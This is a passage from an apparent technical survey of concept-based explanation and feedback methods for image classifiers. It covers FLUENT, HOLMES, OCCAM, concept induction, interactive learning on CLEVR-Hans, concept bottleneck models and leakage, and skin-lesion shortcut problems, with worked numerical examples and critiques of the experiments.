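A pretrained network turns each photograph into a set of features. On top of these features, the researchers train a classifier for the labels and, separately, one predictor for each concept. They then use labelled test pictures to count how often the classifier and each predictor make mistakes. For a new picture $x$, every rule $r$ gets the score

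$$w(r,x) = P(\hat{\ell} \mid \ell_r) \sum_{c \,\models\, r}\ \prod_{i \in r} P(\hat{c}_i \mid c_i)\, P(c_i)$$

Here $\hat{\ell}$ is the classifier's label and $\ell_r$ is the class the rule belongs to, so the first factor is how often pictures of that class get this label. For each concept $i$ in the rule, $\hat{c}_i$ is the predictor's output (present or absent), $c_i$ is the true state, and $P(c_i)$ is how common that state is. The sum covers every combination of true states that satisfies the rule. Each bee rule has one such combination, but a rule with an "or" would have more. A rule's confidence is its score divided by the total for all rules, and FLUENT shows the rule with the highest confidence.

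Here is an example with two of the rules and invented error rates. Suppose the classifier gives the label "green metallic sweat bee" to 90% of real sweat bees and 5% of bumble bees, and that every concept predictor is right 90% of the time, whether the concept is present or absent. Two thirds of the bees have fuzzy bodies, and one third have each of the other three features. In the first photograph, the classifier's label is "green metallic sweat bee", and the predictors find green and pollen but no fuzz and no dense hair. The scores are

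$$w_{\text{sweat}} = 0.9 \times (0.9 \cdot \tfrac13)(0.9 \cdot \tfrac13)(0.9 \cdot \tfrac13)(0.9 \cdot \tfrac23) \approx 0.0146$$

$$w_{\text{bumble}} = 0.05 \times (0.1 \cdot \tfrac23)(0.9 \cdot \tfrac23) = 0.0020$$

The four brackets in the first line are for green, pollen, no fuzz and no dense hair. The two in the second are for fuzz, which the predictor would have had to miss, and no dense hair. The sweat bee rule gets 88% of the two rules' total.

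The second photograph shows a similar bee that isn't carrying pollen. The classifier's label and the other three predictions don't change. The pollen bracket falls from 0.9 · ⅓ to 0.1 · ⅓, which lowers the sweat bee's score to 0.0016. The bumble bee's score stays at 0.0020, because its rule doesn't include pollen. FLUENT would now choose the bumble bee rule, with 55% of the total, even though the classifier and three of the four predictors treat the bee as a sweat bee.

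This happens because each rule is scored only on the concepts it mentions, so a short rule has fewer small numbers to multiply. Mirhaji and colleagues acknowledge that their score can favour shorter rules, and they derive a version that uses all the predictions for every rule. In the second photograph, that version multiplies the bumble bee's score by 0.63 for the missing pollen and by 0.37 for the green, and the sweat bee rule ranks first with 78%. Mirhaji and colleagues used the simpler score in their experiments.

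The second photograph also breaks FLUENT's assumption that each picture fits exactly one rule. A green bee with no pollen, no fuzz and no dense hair fits none of the three rules, and the method has no way to answer "none of these".

After choosing a rule, FLUENT illustrates it. For a required feature, it uses occlusion to highlight the patch whose removal most lowers the score of that feature's concept predictor. For a feature that must be absent, it finds the most similar picture in a collection of bees that have the feature and highlights the feature there. The highlights therefore come from the concept predictors, not the classifier that produced the label. Removing some patch will always lower the score most, so FLUENT would highlight a "fuzzy body" in the second photograph even though its own predictor had not found one.

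### Twelve networks and two collections

Mirhaji and colleagues tested FLUENT with 12 pretrained networks on two collections of images. One contained artificial pictures, with three invented classes, 16 invented patterns and two rules per class. The other contained photographs of six species of bee, two for each rule. The table gives their results for four of the networks, as percentages of 300 artificial pictures and 600 bee photographs.

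| Network | Artificial: label correct | Artificial: rule from correct class | Artificial: exact rule correct | Bees: label correct | Bees: rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39.0 | 85.3 | 69.7 | 91.2 | 87.8 |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 99.3 | 99.7 | 93.7 | 99.7 | 85.8 |
| ViT-B/16 (DINO) | 99.7 | 99.7 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 84.3 |
| Swin-B | 99.0 | 99.0 | 94.7 | 99.7 | 98.2 |

An accurate classifier doesn't guarantee that FLUENT will find the right rules. A second version of ConvNeXt V2-L, with different pretraining, labelled 94.7% of the artificial pictures correctly, but FLUENT found the right rule for only 54.0% of them. The concept predictors for this classifier averaged 56.9% accuracy, little better than guessing. But for the weak ResNet-50 classifier, the concept predictors made up for many wrong labels.

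For all 12 networks, the rules were 1.5 to 21.8 percentage points less accurate on the bees than the classifier's labels. Mirhaji and colleagues point out that features such as pollen can be hidden or temporary in field photographs. The preference for short rules may have made this worse, as in the invented example. Confidence was a poor warning of such errors, averaging 0.967 for ConvNeXt V2-L although about one rule in seven was wrong.

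Even these figures may be too favourable. The researchers also used all 600 bee photographs to estimate the classifier's error rates, and 447 of them appear to come from the same sightings as training pictures. No one checked which features were visible in each photograph. The answer key lists pollen as a feature of every sweat bee, so it would count the sweat bee rule as correct even for a bee with no pollen. The paper reports no test with users, although its purpose is to help beginners.

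### What the rule explains

Mirhaji and colleagues state that the chosen rule is "not a reconstruction of the classifier's internal decision process". The rule is an interpretation of the predicted label and concepts, based on the expert's criteria. This disclaimer is unusually clear for a method that explains classifiers, and it is important for understanding the output.

Suppose two classifiers use the same network features, but one recognises sweat bees by the green thorax and the other by the flowers the bees tend to visit. If both make the same mistakes equally often and give a photograph the same label, FLUENT will return the same rule for both, with the same confidence and highlights. The concept predictors show that the network's features contain information about green thoraxes, since they could not work otherwise, but not that the classifier uses it.

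With ResNet-50, the chosen rule belonged to a different class from the classifier's label in two thirds of the artificial pictures. A rule for one class can't be the reason a classifier chose another. The same mismatch occurred in 1.5% to 36.5% of the bee photographs, depending on the network.

So FLUENT explains why an entomologist might give the bee a certain name, based on what the concept predictors found. That could be useful for teaching, or as a second opinion when the rule and the label don't match. Someone who wants to know whether the classifier relies on flowers needs a method whose explanation would change if the classifier changed.

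### Hiding parts of an animal

*HOLMES* gets its vocabulary from a knowledge base too, but it tests each word on the classifier. Dibitonto, Garcea and colleagues (2024), in *HOLMES*, use the relation "part of". A horse, for example, has a head, a torso, legs and a tail. The method works as follows:

1. Look up the visible parts of the class and collect pictures of each, from an annotated dataset or from web searches such as "sorrel head" (a sorrel is a reddish-brown horse).
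2. Train a part detector that keeps the classifier's own feature layers unchanged and learns only new final layers.
3. Use Grad-CAM on the detector to find each part in the photograph, and grey out the top 17% of the pixels.
4. Run the original classifier on the altered photograph and measure how far the score for its class falls.

A part appears in the explanation only if the score falls by more than 10% and the detector recognised that part reliably in testing.

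Dibitonto and colleagues applied HOLMES to VGG16. Hiding one part lowered the class score by an average of 49% for 13 classes with annotated parts and 42% for 81 classes with parts from web searches. Hiding the most important part in each picture lowered it by 82% and 73%, respectively. Among the web-search classes, the average drop from hiding the most important part ranged from 23% for zebras to 95% for Persian cats. Perhaps the score for zebras drops so little because their stripes remain visible whichever part is hidden.

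These explanations are connected to the classifier in two ways. The detector can use only information that the classifier's feature layers extract, and the score that falls when a part is hidden is the classifier's own. If the classifier relied only on the grass, hiding just the head should have little effect on that score.

But the pixels the method hides don't always match the word. Dibitonto and colleagues report that the masks for a sorrel's legs and hooves can be almost identical, and that a mask for legs may include some of the ground. So a large drop for "legs" could come from hooves or grass. The masks also have a fixed size, and greying out a sixth of a picture near its subject will often lower the score whichever part is hidden. The researchers compared their combined heat maps with hiding patches in random order, and the maps did much better. A similar comparison for each part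 would show how much of a 49% drop is due to the part itself.

### Painting objects out

OCCAM doesn't need a list of parts or access to the inside of the classifier. Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, have a language model that can process images suggest concepts for each picture. A segmentation model outlines each concept, and another program paints it out, filling the gap to match the surroundings. The contribution of concept $k$ is the fall in the classifier's score for its original answer $\hat{y}$:

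$$s_{x,k} = f_{\hat{y}}(x) - f_{\hat{y}}(\tilde{x}_k)$$

where $\tilde{x}_k$ is the picture without the concept.

For three classifiers, painting out a concept lowered confidence by 47% to 52% on average, and painting out the most influential concept in each picture lowered it by 94% to 96%. For CE-FAM, a rival method that uses the classifier's activations, the drops were 44% to 49% and 84% to 88%.

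The results for many pictures go into an ontology, a structured record that links classes, images and concepts with the measured effect of each removal. A language model can then query the ontology and write a report on how the classifier recognises a class. Four language models and 30 people rated such reports for five classes on a scale from 1 to 5. Reports written with the ontology averaged 4.78, and those written from the same measurements as plain text averaged 4.31. The judges rated how well each report fitted a set of images, which is easier to assess than whether the report is true of the classifier.

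One of the reports concludes that a classifier recognises macaws mainly by "parrot", "avian", "tropical bird", "macaw" and "plumage", and much less by the beak or eye. The first four are names for the whole bird. Painting out what any of them refers to removes the macaw from the picture, so a large drop is expected and doesn't show which property of the bird mattered. The 94% to 96% figures may partly reflect such removals.

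Other words describe something that can't be removed on its own. In pictures of volleyball, "youth" was among the most influential concepts for SigLIP, a vision-language model, but a program can't remove a player's youth without removing the player. Testing whether age matters would require replacing the young players with older ones in the same positions. OCCAM therefore measures how the classifier responds when pixels are removed, using a language model's description of what those pixels showed.

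### Finding a description for a neuron

Concept induction works in the opposite direction, starting with what activates a neuron and searching an ontology for a description. The names tested earlier, such as "snowy mountain", were labels of this type. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, applied the method to a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets.

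For each of the 64 neurons in a late layer, they collected the pictures that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum, and those that activated it to at most 20%. A program then searched about two million categories from Wikipedia for a description that fits the first group and not the second. It can join categories with "and", so one neuron got the label "footboard and chain". The measure of fit is

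$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{activating pictures that fit} + \text{other pictures that don't fit}}{\text{all pictures in both groups}}$$

If 10 pictures activate a neuron and 90 don't, and "crosswalk" fits 9 of the 10 and 3 of the 90, its coverage is (9 + 87)/100 = 0.96. A description that fits no picture would still score 0.90, so high coverage means little when few pictures activate the neuron.

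Dalal and colleagues therefore tested the labels on new pictures from Google Images. The neuron labelled "cross walk" was activated by 88.7% of the pictures found by searching for that label, compared with 28.9% of those found by searching for other labels. Twenty neurons met the same 80% threshold as in the "snowy mountain" test. On a further set of pictures, 19 of these 20 responded significantly more strongly to pictures for their own label than to pictures for the others.

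The neuron's activations determine which description the program selects, and new pictures can refute that description, so the terms are tied more firmly to the model than an expert's list would be. But the program had data only on which objects each training picture contained, so it would give a neuron that responded to grey surfaces the name of some object that is often grey. As with Network Dissection, a well-matched label doesn't show whether the neuron affects the network's answer.

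An ontology can also be used to compare explanations after the fact, as Ghidini, Perotti and Schifanella proposed in 2019. As Dibitonto and colleagues describe it, the approach relies on the ImageNet classes being entries in WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning. Mistaking a Labrador for a husky is then a smaller error than mistaking it for an aeroplane, because the two dogs are closer together in WordNet. These distances are useful for judging how serious a mistake is, but they come entirely from the dictionary, and the classifier may organise its classes differently. If it confused the two dogs because both stood in snow, the error would still be mild by WordNet distance.

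### Concepts that are enough, and concepts that are necessary

HOLMES hides one part at a time, and OCCAM's basic score removes one concept at a time, so neither can reliably show whether a classifier needs both of two cues or only one of them. If either cue is enough, removing one has no effect because the other remains, and both look irrelevant.

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, address this by testing sets of concepts. An abductive explanation is a smallest set of concepts that keeps the classifier's answer the same when all the other concepts on a list are erased. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set whose erasure changes the answer. "Smallest" means that no concept in the set is superfluous. For the two classifiers at the start, the explanations of a grey box would be:

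| Classifier answers "box" for | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Grey and square | {grey, square} | {grey}; {square} |
| Grey or square | {grey}; {square} | {grey, square} |

The two classifiers give the same answer for the grey box, and the list "grey, square" fits both, but their explanations differ. The "and" and "or" in these explanations come from tests on the classifier, unlike the rules in FLUENT.

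Canizales and colleagues erase concepts from the network's activations and not from the picture. CLIP turns each word on their list into a vector, and a linear map translates the classifier's activations into CLIP's space. There, the program removes the unwanted concepts, translates the result back and runs it through the classifier's last layers. If $z$ stands for the activations, $h$ for the last layers and $k$ for the original answer, a set $X$ has to pass one of these tests:

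$$\text{abductive: } h(z \text{ with only } X \text{ kept}) = k \qquad\quad \text{contrastive: } h(z \text{ with } X \text{ erased}) \neq k$$

Strictly, an abductive explanation should hold no matter which other concepts are erased, but a list of 300 words has far too many combinations to try. The researchers therefore assume that restoring a concept never moves the classifier's output away from its original answer. They report evidence for this assumption, but it could fail for a classifier that counts some concepts against a class.

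In their examples, "harbour" was enough for the answer "ship", and "forest" was enough for "deer". A single picture could have thousands of explanations, but in most of the groups they studied, such as all correctly classified cars, ten or fewer explanations covered every picture. Short explanations usually applied to more pictures than long ones.

Some of the common explanations are strange. When CLIP itself was the classifier, "fairy" and "coal" were each enough for satellite pictures of annual crops, and one explanation for "ship" was "boat, sausage, wreck and sea". CLIP might associate crop pictures with fairies, or the vector for "fairy" might represent something else that crops and fairies share in CLIP's space. VGG19 had the fewest plausible explanations, and Canizales and colleagues suggest that the linear map may be the reason. The classifier's own last layers produce the change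 in the answer, but the link between that change and the word depends on CLIP and, for other classifiers, also on the map.

"Enough" also has a limited meaning here, because the researchers' own erasure method changes only the part of the activations that lies along the vectors for the listed words. "Harbour" is therefore enough for "ship" only together with whatever else the network detected that the list has no word for.

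## A grey cube and feedback on the concept a model has learned

Erasing sets of concepts can reveal that a classifier needs grey to recognise a box, but it leaves the classifier unchanged. Someone who thinks colour shouldn't matter could try to correct it using explanatory interactive learning, a family of methods. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a loop with two steps. First, a program shows a person some pictures with the model's answers and an explanation of each answer, such as a highlighted region, and the person marks what the model is using improperly. The program then uses these corrections to update the model, and the loop repeats.

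### A penalty on marked regions

Training adjusts a network's settings to make one number, the loss, as small as possible. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a term to the loss that grows when the output is sensitive to pixels that a person has marked as irrelevant:

$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\, s_{nd}^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2, \qquad s_{nd} = \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log p_{nk}$$

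The first term is the ordinary loss, which is small when the network gives the right classes high probabilities. The second, which Ross and colleagues call "right reasons", contains the person's feedback. $A_{nd}$ is 1 if pixel value $x_{nd}$ in picture $n$ should not matter, and 0 otherwise. The sensitivity $s_{nd}$ measures how a small change to that value would affect $p_{nk}$, the probabilities the network gives the classes $k$. The third term keeps the network's settings $\theta_i$ small, and the numbers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the second and third terms.

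Suppose a network with two classes calculates its score as $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ is a pixel in a handwritten digit and $x_2$ is a pixel in a marked corner. If the network gives the right class a probability of 0.9, the sensitivity to the corner pixel is $-0.8\,w_2$. A weight of 2 on the corner pixel adds $2.56\,\lambda_1$ to the second term of the loss, while the same weight on the digit pixel adds nothing to that term.

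Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on Decoy MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network's accuracy was 55%, compared with 96% on digits without squares. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, the penalty brought accuracy back to the 96% level.

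The penalty can also make a network learn a different rule. In another experiment, tiny pictures fitted two rules, one about the colours of the corner pixels and one about three pixels in the top row. Networks always learned the corner rule without the penalty, but learned the top-row rule when the penalty covered the corners. This took about 1,000 marked pictures, or only 50 if every training batch included some of them.

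Choosing $\lambda_1$ is difficult in practice. Researchers usually choose such numbers by checking accuracy on pictures held back from training, but these pictures would contain the misleading squares too. Ross and colleagues therefore recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about the same size. They also acknowledge that $A$ can be hard to specify when single pixels mean nothing to the user.

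### The right object and the wrong property

The corner squares were easy to mark because they were separate from the digits, but in ColorMNIST the digits themselves are coloured. Each digit has its own colour in the training pictures, and the colours are shuffled or inverted in the test pictures. In *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021) trained a simple network that correctly classified 100% of the training pictures and 23% of the test pictures. It labelled one zero a nine because the zero had the colour of the training nines. The heat map highlighted the zero, which is where a person would want the network to look, so there was no region to mark as irrelevant.

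To study this problem in more complicated pictures, Stammer and colleagues made CLEVR-Hans, named partly after the horse Clever Hans. It uses the software behind CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with simple solid objects. The smaller version, CLEVR-Hans3, has three classes:

- Class 1 contains a large cube and a large cylinder. In training, the large cube is always grey.
- Class 2 contains a small metal cube and a small sphere. In training, the sphere is always metal.
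- Class 3 contains a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere, with no misleading property.

Each class has 3,000 training pictures, 750 validation pictures with the same misleading properties, and 750 test pictures. In the test pictures, the large cube in class 1 can be any colour and the small sphere in class 2 can be metal or rubber.

Stammer and colleagues point out that a heat map for class 1 can correctly highlight the large grey cube without showing whether the network responded to "large", "cube" or "grey". Feedback on the map can't make this distinction either. For the grey box and its two channels, a penalty calculated from the heat map would be the same for all four models.

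### A model that lists objects and attributes

Their alternative is a neuro-symbolic concept learner, a two-part model that turns a picture into named properties and then classifies the picture from those properties alone.

The first is the object module. It uses Slot Attention, which divides the information in a picture among a fixed number of slots (ten here), ideally with one object in each. The module then describes every object by its shape, size, colour, material and position in a table with a row for each object and columns such as "large", "cube" and "grey".

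The second part, the reasoning module, predicts the class from the table. It is a Set Transformer, a neural network whose output doesn't depend on the order of the rows. The order shouldn't affect the prediction because "a cube and a cylinder" describes the same scene as "a cylinder and a cube".

To explain a prediction, Stammer and colleagues apply Integrated Gradients to the table instead of the pixels, with a table of zeros as the baseline, and keep only the positive scores. The explanation can therefore score "grey" high and "cube" low for the same object. The slots also record where each object is, so the model can show a heat map of the objects with high scores.

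A user corrects the explanation by filling in a table of ones and zeros. The penalty is the squared difference between the two tables, averaged over the $N$ pictures:

$$\lambda\, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{d} (A_{id} - \hat{e}_{id})^2$$

Here $\hat{e}_{id}$ is the explanation's score for entry $d$ in picture $i$, and $A_{id}$ is 1 if that entry should matter. Suppose the explanation gives the cube 0.3 for "large", 0.2 for "cube" and 0.9 for "grey", while the user's table has 1, 1 and 0. The squared differences add up to 0.49 + 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.94. If training changes the scores to 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the total falls to 0.03.

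### Accuracy after feedback

The researchers compared this model with an ordinary convolutional network, each with and without feedback. The ordinary network's feedback was outlines of the relevant objects, which the penalty compared with its Grad-CAM maps. The last column shows the gap between validation and test accuracy (smaller is better). *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) uses this gap to measure reliance on shortcuts.

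| Collection | Model | Validation | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 | Ordinary network | 99.6% | 70.3% | 29.2 |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | Ordinary network, heat-map feedback | 99.7% | 70.8% | 28.9 |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | Object-and-attribute model | 98.6% | 81.7% | 16.8 |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | Object-and-attribute model, table feedback | 100.0% | 91.3% | 8.7 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | Ordinary network | 96.1% | 84.5% | 11.6 |
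| CLEVR-Hans7 | Ordinary network, heat-map feedback | 96.1% | 89.3% | 6.8 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | Object-and-attribute model | 96.9% | 91.0% | 5.9 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | Object-and-attribute model, table feedback | 98.8% | 95.0% | 3.8 |

On CLEVR-Hans3, feedback on heat maps turned vague maps into ones that clearly highlighted the relevant objects, but it raised test accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. Feedback on the table of attributes raised accuracy by 9.6 points.

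Heat-map feedback did help on CLEVR-Hans7, raising accuracy by 4.8 points. This version has seven classes, four of them with misleading properties, and some of its rules concern position or number, such as three spheres in the left half of the picture. Knowing which objects matter may be more useful when the rules are this complicated. The ordinary network also did better on CLEVR-Hans7 to begin with. The appendix to the preprint, *Right for the Right Concept* (2020), suggests that this is because, with more classes, large grey cubes appear in more pictures that don't belong to class 1, so grey is a weaker clue.

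### Never use grey

Correcting pictures one at a time is tedious, so Stammer and colleagues also tried a single rule for all of them, that grey should never matter. They enforced it with the penalty from Ross and colleagues, but took derivatives with respect to the entries in the table instead of the pixels. Accuracy on class 1 rose from 53.0% to 83.6%.

Accuracy over all three classes rose much less, from 81.7% to 83.3%. The rule clearly reduced the reliance on grey, but since the classes are the same size, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%. Stammer and colleagues describe the overall effect as a minor advantage and don't discuss this loss. The revised model may have assigned some pictures from other classes to class 1. Class 1 accuracy also varied a lot between the five training runs, with a standard deviation of 8.4 points.

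### What else changed besides the feedback

The experiment supports correcting concepts instead of regions for the grey cube. But the two models differed in more than the kind of feedback, so the table doesn't establish that people should correct concepts in general.

More than half of the improvement from 70.3% to 91.3% came from replacing the ordinary network, before any feedback was given. The object module had also been trained on the original CLEVR pictures, with labels for every object's attributes, so it could already tell "grey" from "cube". The ordinary network had to learn the difference from pictures in which the two appeared together in class 1. *Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (2025) describes another system, NEUMANN, that avoids the misleading properties without any corrections. It combines a similar pretrained object module with background knowledge that its designers wrote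 for the task.

Comparing how much each model gained from feedback is better, but the two models received different information. The outlines showed which objects mattered, while the tables also showed which of their attributes did. A fairer test would give the object-and-attribute model only the information in the outlines, by marking every attribute of the relevant objects. If accuracy stayed near 82%, the content of the feedback would explain the gain. One could also train the ordinary network on copies of the pictures with recoloured cubes. Stammer and colleagues consider such counterexamples inconvenient, though they would be fairly easy to make in computer-generated scenes.

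A program supplied all of this feedback, giving the outlines or the correct class rules for the training pictures as if it were a user who knew the task perfectly. A user who could state the full rule for every class might not need to train a reasoning module. "Never use grey" is closer to what a real user might say after noticing a problem, and it led to 83.3% accuracy rather than 91.3%.

The researchers also assumed that the object module's descriptions were almost always right. When they gave the reasoning module the true descriptions, feedback made its test accuracy nearly perfect, so most of the remaining errors on CLEVR-Hans3 probably came from the object module.

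### Better heat maps without better answers

Later experiments also found that feedback can improve a heat map more than it improves the model. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019) had already noted that successors to the penalty from Ross and colleagues generally raised accuracy slightly on real data and much more on synthetic data.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, compared several ways of using feedback on pictures of clothes pasted onto photographic backgrounds. They added one of three shortcuts to the training pictures: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background matched to the class, or a colour cast over the whole picture. The feedback was always an outline of the garment. Some methods used it to penalise heat maps that extended outside the outline. Another, called Sufficiency, used it to make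 extra training pictures that showed only the garment.

The penalties increased the share of the heat map inside the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy without the shortcut rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on the garment alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. This method worked best for corner squares and for backgrounds strongly linked to the class, because isolating the garment removes both. The colour cast was harder to correct because it also affected the garment, so the shortcut and the evidence shared the same pixels, as with the grey cube.

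Dembinsky and colleagues explain the penalties' results with Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it. A heat map that highlights the garment normally indicates that the network uses the garment, but training can produce such a map even when the network doesn't. Even the modest gains in accuracy may be overstated, because the researchers chose the feedback strength for each method that gave the best accuracy on test pictures without the shortcut. A user who needed feedback to remove a shortcut might not have such pictures.

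*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback on 1,830 photographs of people. It used the "right reasons" penalty, CAIPI (which adds copies of a picture with an altered background and the same label), and a combination of the two. The baseline network was right 74.6% of the time. Only two of the 22 versions with feedback did better, the best of them at 75.4%, a difference of about two test pictures. The version whose heat maps best matched the outlines of people had an overlap score of 0.50, compared with 0.32 for the baseline, but its accuracy was 66.1%.

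Lower accuracy isn't always a failure here. If men and women tend to appear in different settings in both the training and test pictures, a network that ignores the setting loses a useful clue. But the outlines included people's clothes, so this feedback couldn't discourage a network from judging gender by clothing, one of the stereotypes Satriani and colleagues wanted to address.

The penalties may also fail because the heat maps are unreliable, as Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) argue in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*. They propose training the network to have more stable explanations as well as correct ones, and report 20% fewer misclassified test pictures than the best earlier methods.

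### Concept bottleneck models

The object-and-attribute model resembles a better-known design, the concept bottleneck model. This is a network that first predicts a list of concepts and then predicts the class from the list:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested the design on knee X-rays and on the bird photographs that Aysel and colleagues later used. For the birds, the concepts were their recorded properties. The design's main attraction is that a user can correct the list. If the network misses a bird's striped chest, the user switches "striped chest" on, and $f$ calculates the species again.

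Other designs let people make the correction in different ways. *Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025) gives every concept its own heat map, so a user can raise or lower the concept in one part of the picture. In *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026), users correct the example image, or prototype, that the model has matched to part of a picture. One such correction can fix several related concepts.

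These corrections change the answer for one picture but not the model. If a bottleneck model had learned that class 1 needs a grey cube, a user could get the right class for a red cube by setting "grey" to "yes". But that correction would be false, and the model would make the same mistake on the next red cube.

### When a concept carries more than its name

The corrections also assume that each value in the list means what its label says. It may not, because of what researchers call leakage. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures it as the extra information that a predicted concept carries about the class, beyond what the concept's true value carries. In the notation of *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), a concept leaks in this way if

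$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

where $\hat{C}_i$ is the predicted concept, $C_i$ is its true value, $Y$ is the class, and $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Suppose every picture in a collection contains a grey object and half the pictures belong to class 1. The true value of "grey" is always "yes", so it can't help distinguish the classes. But the network might output 0.9 for "grey" in class 1 and 0.7 in other classes. Both values round to "yes", so the concept looks perfectly accurate, yet the second part of the model can identify class 1 by checking whether the value is above 0.8. If a user sees 0.7 for a grey object and corrects it to 1, the model will wrongly answer "class 1".

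The usual training data for birds make leakage easier. As *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) explains, all training pictures of a species have the same concept labels. A network can therefore label "black throat" correctly by recognising the species in some other way, even if the throat is hidden.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concepts. A model that depends on their meaning should then do no better than guessing, or 10% accuracy with ten classes. The paper reports that label-free bottleneck models, which get their concepts without human labels, have strong leakage because their final layer uses class information contained in the exact concept values.

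A low leakage score doesn't prove that a model uses its concepts, though. In *Measuring What Matters*, a design called ECBM scored only 0.002, compared with 0.052 for standard bottleneck models and 0.108 for the leakiest design. ECBM predicts the class directly from the picture, so it doesn't rely on information leaking through the concepts.

One remedy is to round each concept to "yes" or "no" before the final step, as in the "hard" bottleneck models discussed in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). Stammer and colleagues rounded shape, size and colour this way for simplicity, and this probably made their feedback more effective. With exact values, the value for "cube" might have given the model the same information even after feedback not to use "grey".

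Rounding doesn't help if the concept itself is wrong. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies models that reach high accuracy with poor concepts, even when their designers supply the correct rule for combining the concepts. For example, an object module could be trained on CLEVR-Hans3 without attribute labels, using only the rule "a large cube and a large cylinder means class 1". It could learn to call some large grey objects "cubes" and still get class 1 right. The explanation would show "large cube", and the instruction never to use grey would have no effect, because the model wouldn't be using an entry called "grey". Stammer and colleagues avoided this problem by pretraining with attribute labels, which most real collections of photographs don't have.

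### Removing a concept and retraining

In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) start from models that find their own concepts and let a user delete the ones that shouldn't matter, such as "beach" for recognising birds. They argue that deleting concepts isn't enough, because the remaining ones may contain some of the same information and the model may have relied too heavily on the deleted ones to work well without them.

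Their method, CBDebug, therefore retrains the model. It first measures how strongly each training picture shows the deleted concepts, then gives more weight to pictures that break the link between these concepts and the class. Suppose there are 50 waterbirds, 45 of them on beaches, and 50 landbirds, 5 of them on beaches. If beaches and birds were unrelated, each of the four combinations would have 25 pictures. The 45 waterbirds on beaches each get a weight of 25/45, or 0.56, and the 5 waterbirds elsewhere each get a weight of 25/5, or 5. Because large weights on a few pictures can make training unstable, CBDebug also alters some of the typical pictures, for instance by adding an image of bamboo to a picture of a waterbird on water.

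Retraining improved accuracy on the worst-performing group of pictures by up to 26% over the original model. Enouen and Galhotra tested it with feedback from people and from a language model. However, the weights can only help if the training pictures include exceptions, and in CLEVR-Hans3 no training picture in class 1 has a large cube of another colour. Users also have to keep or delete a concept for all classes at once, which is a problem when the concept misleads the model about one class but is useful for another. This may have happened with grey in the "never use grey" experiment.

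### How people use the controls

Most of these experiments simulated the user, so they provide little evidence about whether people can give good feedback. Pesenti and colleagues asked 713 people to check boxes that supposedly showed where an image classifier had found a face in a blurred photograph, and to move the misplaced ones. The corrections were generally satisfactory, and the order in which people saw good and bad boxes made little difference. But the classifier was fictitious, so nobody could measure whether the corrections would have improved it. Moving a box onto a face is also easier than deciding whether a classifier should use colour.

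Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, studied 705 people who used real bottleneck models. In the first of two studies, participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, and the model was right about eight emails in ten. Participants were right 76% of the time without help, 81% when they saw only the model's answer, and 83% when they also saw its concepts, whether or not they could change them. The concepts helped most when the model was wrong. People who saw the concepts but couldn't change them were then right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. In the second study, participants told two species of sparrow apart. Across both studies, Bogani and colleagues found that bottleneck models helped when the task seemed difficult, the concepts were easy to identify, and people used the controls.

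People don't always use the controls to correct mistakes. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts' changes were split almost evenly between correcting errors and adjusting features, and lay people with accurate models mostly made adjustments. Many of them were apparently trying to find out how the model would react. A system that treated every change as feedback would also learn from these experiments, so it would need to ask users which changes they meant as corrections.

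## Auditing and correcting a skin-lesion classifier

Stammer and colleagues could tell their model to ignore grey because its table had an entry for "grey". An ordinary neural network has no such entry, so anyone who wants to change what it has learned about a concept must first find that concept among its channels. Researchers have tried both steps on classifiers that diagnose skin cancer from photographs.

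Many of these photographs come from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) used a collection with 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant lesions. About half of the benign images showed a coloured patch, such as a sticking plaster, and none of the malignant ones did. A network can therefore score well by treating a patch as a sign of a harmless lesion, which would be dangerous for a patient with a patch next to a melanoma. Rulers, ink marks and reflections cause similar problems.

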